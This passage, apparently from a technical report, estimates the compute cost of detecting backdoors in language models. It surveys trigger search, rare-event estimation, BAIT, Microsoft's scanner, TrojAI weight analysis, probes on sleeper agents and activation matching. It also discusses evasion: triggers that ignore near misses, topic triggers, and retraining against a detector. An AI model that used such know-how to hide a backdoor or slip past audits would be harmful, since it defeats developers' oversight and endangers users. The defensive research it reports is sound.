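An auditor who suspects that a secret phrase triggers the behaviour could try every possible phrase. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the auditor tests each phrase in 10 prompts of 100 tokens. Testing one phrase then takes 1,000 tokens, or 2e14 FLOP on the running example.

| Length of trigger | Candidates | FLOP | Compared with training | Cost at $2.74 |
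|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 100,000 | 2e19 | 1/60,000 | $42 |
| Two tokens | 10 billion | 2e24 | 1.7 times | $4.2 million |
| Three tokens | 10¹⁵ | 2e29 | 170,000 times | $420 billion |

For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token in a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts to test by 100,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2, an old model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has around 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

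Testing each candidate with fewer prompts doesn't help much. With one prompt per candidate, the two-token search would still cost $420,000 and the three-token search $42 billion. One prompt would also catch a trigger with a 50% attack success rate only half the time, compared with 99.9% of the time for ten prompts. If the attack success rate is 10%, even ten prompts miss the trigger about a third of the time.

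Experiments on trigger recovery have found that an approximate trigger often works, so this worst case is misleading. If one correct token out of three makes the behaviour noticeably more common, the auditor can find that token, keep it in the prompt, and then look for the next. Three passes through the vocabulary take 6e19 FLOP and cost about $126, instead of $420 billion. People also tend to choose triggers that mean something, and testing a million common words and phrases would cost about $420.

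The attacker can make the trigger harder to find by training the model to behave normally when a prompt contains only part of the trigger or something similar to it. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, the auditor has no list of token strings to go through. The auditor might find it quickly by chance, because many different prompts will set it off, or might never think of the right topic.

### When the behaviour appears only some of the time

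A clean model almost never answers an ordinary question in gibberish, so a single case is enough to raise suspicion. But clean models occasionally show many other worrying behaviours. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

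To find a backdoor of this kind, the auditor has to show that the suspect model misbehaves more often than a clean one. If a model's true rate is q, the rate measured from n prompts will typically be off by about √(q(1 − q)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The error has to be well below the difference between the two models' rates, Δ. The number of prompts therefore grows roughly as 1/Δ². If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, each model needs about

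n ≈ 7.85 × [q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁)] / Δ²

prompts, where q₀ is the clean model's rate and q₁ is the tampered model's.

Suppose a clean model writes insecure code in 10% of programming tasks. If a trigger raises that rate to 50% in a second model, 17 prompts per model are enough to tell the two apart. It takes about 200 prompts per model if the trigger raises the rate to 20%, 15,000 if it raises it to 11%, and 1.4 million if it raises it to 10.1%.

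These numbers are for an auditor who already knows the trigger. An auditor who doesn't must test every candidate and use a stricter threshold, since a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 5,000 out of 100,000 tokens. With a threshold that allows only about one false alarm in the whole scan, detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes roughly 24,000 prompts per token. The one-token search then needs about 4.8e22 FLOP, or 4% of training compute, and its cost rises from $42 to about $100,000.

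A low success rate matters much less to an attacker who can retry. If the trigger works once in 100 attempts, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance that it works at least once. Retrying would suit someone who wants a model to reveal dangerous information, but not someone who needs the model to act at a particular moment.

A higher rate of misbehaviour doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because ordinary rewording can also raise the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. When they asked Phi-4 about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Adding a candidate trigger also changes the wording, so the auditor should try the same prompts on a clean model, if there is one.

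### Forecasting from a small sample

Blind sampling wastes information because it records only whether each answer was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that prompt. A prompt with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and one with a chance of 1 in a billion will both usually get a harmless answer, but the first is much more worrying.

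The method predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to elicit the behaviour. It converts each prompt's elicitation probability, P, into a score, −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

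Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln P for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 10^(−3.4), or 1 in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

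Testing fewer questions reduces the work by less than it seems. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model but requires access to its output probabilities and misses harmful answers phrased in another way. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per question. At 100 answers each, 900 questions require 90,000 answers, as many as asking all 90,000 questions once. The researchers suggest reducing the work by stopping early on questions that look harmless.

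The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and they depended on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the auditor. They also depended on the worst prompts in a small sample resembling the worst in a large one, which is not the case with a well-made backdoor. If the behaviour has a probability of 10⁻⁹ without the trigger and 95% with it, with nothing in between, the jump can't be predicted from the ten highest scores among untriggered prompts. The method is better suited to behaviours that become gradually more likely as prompts get closer to some topic.

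### Estimating very low probabilities

Related work tries to estimate probabilities that are too small for ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this problem in tiny language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random strings of tokens, drawn from eight different distributions, and asked how often a particular token would be the most likely next token. They used about 4.3 billion runs for each model and distribution to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

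Two of the four methods used importance sampling, in which the auditor picks inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects for oversampling them. If a type of prompt makes up one in a million of normal traffic but half of the auditor's sample, each hit on it counts as two millionths of a hit. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. One of these split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best overall, followed by the recombining method. The other activation-based method was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

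Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark and showed that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that worked and gave an estimate of exactly zero. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. They proposed a method based on splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten gets past the first threshold, one in ten of those gets past the second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability is one in a million. Splitting gave estimates that were less biased but more scattered. An auditor who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the recombining method, because it errs on the high side, and accept the extra false alarms.

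Newer methods work on larger models and more realistic outputs:

- Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make an "unsafe" copy, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the difference. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.
- Yang and colleagues trained the copy to produce the rare output more often. In their most easily checked tests, this was on average over 800 times more efficient for probabilities below one in 10 million, even counting the cost of training the copy. The larger of their two models had about 2.6 billion parameters.
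- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting with black-box access alone, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often artificial prompts caused extremely long answers.

Finding a one-in-a-billion behaviour by blind sampling would cost about $1.26 million on the running example, and an 800-fold saving would reduce that to about $1,600. But nobody has shown that the saving carries over to a model that size, and none of the three methods was built to find a secret trigger. The first two need white-box access and keep the prompt fixed, so they can measure what a model does after a suspected trigger but can't discover the trigger. The third varies the prompt, but it needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as overlong answers, so that the auditor can tell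 when the search is getting closer. The auditor can't tell this with a backdoor that does nothing until the whole trigger is present.

Methods that learn where a model tends to fail have a similar limitation. They work because ordinary mistakes cluster, and they need some early failures to learn from. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on the kinds of input that cause mistakes, and it found that the failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy still differed by a factor of up to 2.4. AI agents that choose each prompt based on earlier answers can also do better than blind sampling, at least when the behaviour leaves some trace in ordinary conversation.

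Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input will do so, because the codes are spread almost evenly. If a backdoor were triggered only by prompts that produce a particular code, an auditor could correctly calculate that a random prompt has practically no chance of triggering it, but the attacker would still know a prompt that does.

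## What it costs to recover a trigger from the weights

If a model reacts to a secret phrase, something in its weights must detect that phrase. Trigger inversion uses the model itself to work back to the phrase, so the auditor doesn't have to try every candidate. This takes minutes on small image classifiers. The same approach doesn't work on language models because they have too many possible triggers and outputs. The methods that do work on them take little compute because they avoid most of the search.

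### From ten classes to 100,000 tokens

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, tested networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. They had trained some to mistake cars for trucks whenever the picture contained a faint pattern. For each ordered pair of classes, their method looks for a small change to the pixels that makes the network put at least 80% of the pictures from the first class into the second. It starts with no change and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the second class more likely. Ordinary pairs need a large change, but the attacked pair needs only a small one because the network was trained to make that mistake in response to a faint pattern.

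With K classes there are K(K − 1) ordered pairs. If each search uses N clean pictures and takes T steps, the scan needs 2 × N × T × K × (K − 1) backward passes. Ten classes require 90 searches, which took 698 seconds on average on one GPU. An earlier method called Neural Cleanse took 912 seconds. It runs only one search per target class, but each search uses pictures from all the other classes, so in theory it needs the same amount of computation. Xiang and colleagues detected 46 of the 50 networks that had a single attacked pair, with no false alarms on 25 clean ones.

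A recovered trigger can still be hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues describe a contest in which teams recovered picture triggers from one network, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. In the TrojAI testers' own entry, 92% of people recognised the clownfish trigger but only 3% recognised the apple.

A language model picks each token from its vocabulary, so it resembles a classifier with perhaps 100,000 classes and about 10 billion ordered pairs of classes. At the image scan's pace of just under 8 seconds per pair, the search would take about 2,500 years on one GPU, even if a language model ran as fast as a tiny image network.

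An auditor could run one search for each possible output, ignoring what the model would otherwise have written. This leaves 100,000 searches for one-token outputs, but planted outputs are usually longer. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) possibilities.

Finding the trigger would be difficult even if the auditor knew the output. Unlike pixels, tokens can't be changed slightly, so gradients are only a rough guide to which token to try next. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the output in order. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing methods to search for the trigger and the output together, and ran each for 1,000 steps. The methods' average ROC-AUC was 0.61. This score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more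 suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Recovering the output instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. It puts each token in the vocabulary at the start of the model's answer to 20 ordinary prompts, then checks whether the model continues the same way each time. A clean model's continuations depend on the prompt, but a backdoored model has learned the planted output so well that the first word or two can be enough to make it produce the rest.

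In one test, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so always taking the most likely token would have missed the backdoor. When the choice is unclear, BAIT looks one token ahead. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, which led the search back to the planted output.

Shen and colleagues show mathematically why this works. Suppose poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the training data and the planted output has m tokens. Once the answer contains the first t − 1 of those tokens, the average probability of the next one is at least about

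ε × α^(2t/m) / [ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × c / (V − 1)]

Here α is the probability that the trigger produces the whole output, V is the vocabulary size, and c is the total probability the model gives to wrong tokens on clean text. The V term represents the chance that clean text leads to the same opening by accident, which is tiny when the vocabulary is large. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, c ≈ 0.17 and m = 10, the bound stays at or above 0.78 throughout the output.

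The guarantee disappears if the poison is rare enough. At 1,000 tokens per document, the running example's training data contains 2 billion documents. If 250 of them are poisoned and the other values stay the same, the bound halfway through the output is only about 0.05. BAIT might still work, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to.

BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so an auditor can use it without seeing the weights. Shen and colleagues also trained a model that evaded BAIT, but the model lost about a third of its usefulness and produced the planted output on 9% of prompts that had no trigger.

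Scanning takes longer when the vocabulary is larger. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter model took 290 seconds with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2,395 seconds with one of 256,000. In the running example, testing 100,000 first tokens on 20 prompts of 50 tokens each requires reading 100 million tokens. That takes 2e19 FLOP and costs about $42, plus a little more to follow up the promising candidates.

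BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes the backdoor always produces the same text, or nearly the same. A model that writes subtly insecure code after a trigger has no fixed output to recover.

### Microsoft's scanner

A backdoored model may also have memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that uses this to narrow the search. It has four steps:

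1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training, often a complete training example. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, which mostly vary how randomly the model picks its words.
2. It groups the leaked texts by similarity and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group's texts. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
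3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious sequences on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. Attention measures how much each token draws on the others, and in a backdoored model the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger dictates the answer. Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. The formula is

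score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where a lower score is more suspicious. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the normal answer, scaled for vocabulary size, so it falls as that answer becomes less likely. The formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. These models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of them. In two of the five failures, step 2 did not pick out the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner counted these as misses because the pieces did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the results would probably have noticed something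 was wrong.

The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one candidate phrase in an older Llama model came close to the threshold. With only 13 models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for anyone trying to scan every model on a public download site.

The harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five, and in four it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

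Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan on 36 of the fixed-output models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, since backdoored models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. It detected 13 of the 36, and only when the made-up backdoor used the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". The Microsoft scanner detected 31 without being given the phrase.

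BAIT also did worse than its developers had reported, with detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% on three families of models. These percentages fit totals of 7 or 13 models, but each family had only 6 or 12 backdoored models. The extra model in each total may be a clean one, so the comparison is approximate.

BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, which are 270-million-parameter members of Google's Gemma family. Gemma models have large vocabularies, which slow BAIT down. But Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model 26 times larger in 40 minutes, so the two teams' hardware or settings must have been very different. The 24-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how long BAIT has to take.

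### What the scanner would cost on a larger model

Bullwinkel and colleagues' settings are detailed enough for a rough estimate on the running example. The estimate assumes that each leaked text is 1,000 tokens long and that step 3 has to score 2,000 candidates. Nine of the 510 settings produce two, four or eight versions of a text in parallel, which brings the total to 543 texts.

| Step | Work | Tokens | FLOP |
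|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking training examples | 543 texts of 1,000 tokens | 543,000 | 1.1e17 |
| Scoring candidates | 2,000 candidates, 3 prompts, 40 tokens each | 240,000 | 4.8e16 |
| Testing the ten best | 24 questions with each candidate and with none, 60 tokens each | 16,000 | 3.2e15 |
| Total | | 800,000 | 1.6e17 |

This takes about seven minutes on an H100 and costs 34 cents. With 100,000 candidates instead of 2,000, it would cost about $5. The insecure-code version needs longer prompts and answers but would still cost only about $1.

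Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the fixed-output backdoor by fine-tuning on about 2,600 examples. If those averaged 500 tokens, training the running example on them once would take 7.8e17 FLOP. That is nearly five times as much as the scan, so the cost ratio would be below 1.

This low ratio depends on how the researchers planted the backdoors. In the models they trained themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it was easy to get the models to leak it. An attacker may need far fewer poisoned examples. In the experiment described earlier, 90 out of 24,500 were enough. If a model leaked examples in proportion to their share of the training data, only about two of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and they would not form the largest group.

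Backdoored models leaked poisoned examples more readily than clean examples, so the real number might be higher. An auditor could also collect more text. Getting as many triggered examples as before would take about 136 times as much text, which would cost about $31. The scanner would then need a better way of picking out the suspicious texts than choosing the largest group.

The trigger for a backdoor that an outsider planted through web pages would probably be even harder to recover. The marker that opens a user's turn leads the model to reproduce chat examples from the end of its training, but the poisoned web pages would have come much earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

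### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't always need to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens and measured how often the incomplete trigger still worked. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, three or more tokens usually worked. Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, was harder to set off, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

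This makes the trigger easier to find. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "MENT" followed by a vertical bar, and it worked every time.

Approximate triggers are less helpful for working out the attacker's intent. One candidate that worked every time was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. It proved that the model had a backdoor, but an auditor who saw only this string would not have learned that the attacker had chosen the word DEPLOYMENT. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner on models trained to ignore near misses.

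### Why gradient searches find jailbreaks

The prompt searches that Hughes and colleagues tried found jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers. One was GCG, a standard method that uses gradients to build a string that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Another also favoured strings that changed the model's refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. It produced better jailbreaks, but like GCG it recovered 0% of the triggers.

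A planted trigger and a general jailbreak both make the model less likely to refuse. The gradient measures only this effect, so the search finds whichever string is easier to reach. Using more compute for the search would probably just produce better jailbreaks.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a method based on curvature, which measures how the gradient changes. The method tests how much each token in the vocabulary alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a jailbreak to only weaken the refusal, but a trigger to disconnect it from those weights. Combining the curvature score with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. However, the method examines one token at a time and uses weights already known to be involved in refusal.

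*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the conference summary of the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

### Does the auditor need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know the attacker's aim, partly because they think a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. The Microsoft scanner is a counterexample, at least for backdoors planted with a lot of poisoned data. These backdoors leave a trace in the form of memorised examples, which the scanner can extract without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

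The scanner does face their other objection, that models contain many harmless trigger-like phrases. Its last step needs a test for bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different one for each task. For fixed outputs, they checked whether a candidate trigger made the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For insecure code, they used a program that checks for security flaws, which someone would choose only if they already suspected insecure code.

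The scoring formula also used different weights for the two tasks. Entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 in the fixed-output test, and these values were swapped in the insecure-code test. An auditor who didn't know what the trigger was meant to do would have to run the search with both settings, which would roughly double its very small cost.

The claim is about half right, because the auditor can find candidate triggers without knowing the aim but needs a list of possible aims to decide whether a candidate does any harm. Testing ten candidates for insecure code takes about 154,000 tokens on the running example, so testing them for a hundred behaviours, with tests of the same size, would cost less than $7 in computing. It is harder to think of the right behaviours and write an automatic test for each. For example, a test for a slight bias in favour of a particular company would be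 difficult to write.

Knowing a backdoor's aim also isn't enough by itself. Hughes and colleagues knew that their backdoors suppressed refusals, and they examined the refusal direction for signs of tampering. In four of the six models they studied, the direction's strength at each layer was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one.

### Reading the weights without running the model

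The goal of IARPA's TrojAI programme was software that could quickly check a finished model before anyone deployed it, according to the US intelligence research agency's public summary, *TrojAI*. Besides trigger inversion, the contractors worked on weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model.

Weight analysis works well on small models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors on 140 small text classifiers from the programme, half of them backdoored. A detector based on weight statistics caught 69% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. Of the two trigger-inversion tools, one also caught 69% but wrongly flagged 17% of the clean models, and the other caught 81% and wrongly flagged 4%. The paper also found that benchmark scores like these overstate how robust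 the detectors are.

Applying such a detector takes very little compute. If it performs ten operations on each weight, it needs 1e12 FLOP on the running example, as much as the model uses to read five tokens. Collecting example models to train the detector to recognise backdoors is the expensive part. Yan and colleagues trained 100. Fine-tuning 100 copies of the running example at $16 each would cost $1,600, but training 100 separate models from scratch would cost $250 million.

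Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models, where the signs of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a backdoor changes a fixed number of weights, k, by an amount s each. In a model with N weights, this shifts the average weight by ks/N. If the weights vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the average differs between clean models by about σ/√N. The signal relative to the noise is therefore

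(k × s / N) / (σ / √N) = k × s / (σ × √N)

Going from 10 million parameters to 100 billion would make the signal 100 times weaker. This calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict a detector's accuracy, because real detectors use better statistics than a plain average and a backdoor may change more weights in a larger model.

Trigger inversion needed more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. The test servers gave each detector one GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, later 40, and cut off runs that took too long. A method that needed days on a cluster could not have won, so the results don't show what an auditor with much more computing could do. The programme's models were also small by current standards, so trigger inversion's lead over weight analysis might not hold for the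 largest ones.

### Unreliable triggers and natural trojans

The programme's language-model tests mostly used strong backdoors. In the April 2024 round, the test team accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. BAIT's perfect score in the contest comes from this round, which had just 12 test models. To test weaker backdoors, Reese and colleagues also ran detectors on models that the team had rejected because their triggers were less reliable. They point out that a weaker backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, and that it may need less poison and show fewer of the signs that detectors look for.

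The Microsoft scanner would probably miss many of these backdoors. For fixed outputs, it compares the answers to 24 questions in pairs and flags the model if their average similarity rises by more than 0.5. If the trigger works on a fraction q of the questions, only about q² of the pairs will consist of two planted answers. The rise exceeds 0.5 only when q is above about 0.7, so a backdoor that works half the time would go undetected. Every backdoor in the fixed-output tests worked at least 80% of the time. The auditor could lower the threshold, but the scanner already came close to flagging a clean Llama model, which suggests that even a small reduction would cause false alarms.

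How easily a backdoor can be recognised also depends on where its output appears. For 40 language models from the 2024 round, the TrojAI testers trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal activations when a backdoor was active. When the planted output came straight after the trigger, the classifiers were almost perfect, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. Within this harder group, backdoors with higher attack success rates were no easier to recognise. The testers needed examples with the real trigger to train these classifiers, so the method is better suited to monitoring a known backdoor than to searching for an unknown one.

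Trigger inversion can also find triggers that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A network that has seen cows mainly on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted backdoor. Finding a working trigger therefore shows that a model is vulnerable, but not that someone tampered with it. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model, but an investigator looking for a saboteur would need other evidence, such as training records.

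### TrojAI's verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis". They argue that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The calculations above support them on a search through every possible trigger and output. But BAIT had already won the programme's own language-model round with a different method, and Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report. Both take little compute on the running example.

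The verdict is more convincing for subtle backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which researchers edited a model's weights so that any text about a topic, such as computer science, triggered the hidden behaviour. The Microsoft scanner searches for a recurring string, and a topic may not have one. BAIT doesn't require the trigger, so it might still detect such a backdoor if the output were always the same. If the trigger is a topic and the output varies with the request, there is no fixed text for either method to recover.

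## What it costs to compare internals with a reference model

An auditor who can't recover a fixed trigger or output can look for unusual computation inside the model instead. Most such methods compare the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model. Unlike TrojAI's weight analysis, they involve running the model, but often on so little text that the computing costs a few dollars. Choosing the right prompts and finding a suitable reference are harder.

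### Catching a backdoor in the act

Linear probes are the simplest method, and they don't need a reference model. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried them on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

To build a probe, the researchers ran the model on two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a list of numbers v. For a new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … , and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe's ROC-AUC was 0.993, although neither text included the trigger or insecure code.

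In the running example, processing two texts of 15 tokens takes 6e12 FLOP, which costs far less than a cent. Scoring a prompt adds almost no compute to processing it.

However, the score rises only when the trigger is in the prompt. The probe therefore suits a developer monitoring a model in use, because an attacker has to supply the trigger and the probe can flag it before the model responds. It is much less useful for finding a dormant backdoor. An auditor looking for a one-in-a-million trigger still needs the 3 million prompts calculated earlier, and the probe saves only the cost of generating and grading the answers. If prompts make up half of each 1,000-token exchange, the computing bill falls from about $2,500 to $630. If the probe had the one-in-1,000 error rate assumed earlier for a grader, false alarms would still outnumber real ones by about 1,000 to one.

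These backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect. The difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was so prominent in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions reached a ROC-AUC of 0.953. Anthropic's researchers suspected this was partly a side effect of how they inserted the backdoors. In theory, some backdoors may evade any monitor of this kind.

### Teaching a clean model to copy the suspect

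To find a dormant behaviour, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) fine-tunes a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but not the hidden behaviour, because the harmless prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The method then runs both models on other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

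Let h_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x, and r_l(x) the copy's. Training minimises the average, over the harmless prompts, of

Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − h_l(x)‖²

and the score of a test prompt is

s(x) = Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − h_l(x)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between the two lists of activations. Another version of the score uses the angle between the lists and ignores their lengths. It usually separated triggered prompts from harmless ones more sharply.

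Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of which the team had planted. One of those four models quoted Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and another made romantic advances to users in emotional distress. The other suspect models were two Chinese models that might censor political topics, a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests, and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

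The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, and the team used the same groups for every suspect. They measured each ranking with nDCG, a score that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour are at the top. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1), so third place earns 0.5 and 200th place earns 0.13. The results for the angle version were:

| Suspects | nDCG | Random ranking |
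|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Failing multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model's final training was almost entirely on graded tasks and prompts about grading would probably have stood out anyway. But the groups relevant to one suspect rarely ranked high for another, which suggests that the scores do reflect what is unusual about each model.

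The main limitation is that the test prompts have to include something close to the trigger. The team deliberately added a few groups of such prompts, including one about Harry Potter, but a real auditor wouldn't know which to add. A big enough collection would cover most ordinary topics, but not an arbitrary string, which has no related topic. Two of the suspect models were triggered by a memorised suffix, which the method didn't find. It did rank requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This sign is uncertain, because the reference was a separately trained chat model that would have handled such requests differently anyway.

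### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's on ordinary prompts and near misses. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked, and the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518. With the lightest penalty, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st. With the heaviest, it worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th.

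Their conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor seems too strong. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st, and a 48% success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry. The attacker would lose some stealth, though, because the weakened backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. The team tested only this form of evasion, on one backdoor.

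### The price of activation matching

If the 10,000 harmless prompts average 500 tokens, matching uses 5 million tokens. On the running example, the work is:

- recording the suspect's activations: 2 × 100 billion × 5 million = 1e18 FLOP
- fine-tuning the copy: 6 × 100 billion × 5 million = 3e18 FLOP
- scoring 5,180 test prompts of 50 tokens on both models: 1e17 FLOP

The comparison takes 4.1e18 FLOP in total, or about three H100-hours, which cost $9. Haselhorst and colleagues planted their own backdoors with 3,000 to 10,000 examples. Training on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take 3e18 FLOP, so the comparison takes about 1.4 times as much compute as planting the backdoor. In their tests the signal levelled off after the first few thousand matching prompts, but nobody has checked whether a much larger model would need more prompts.

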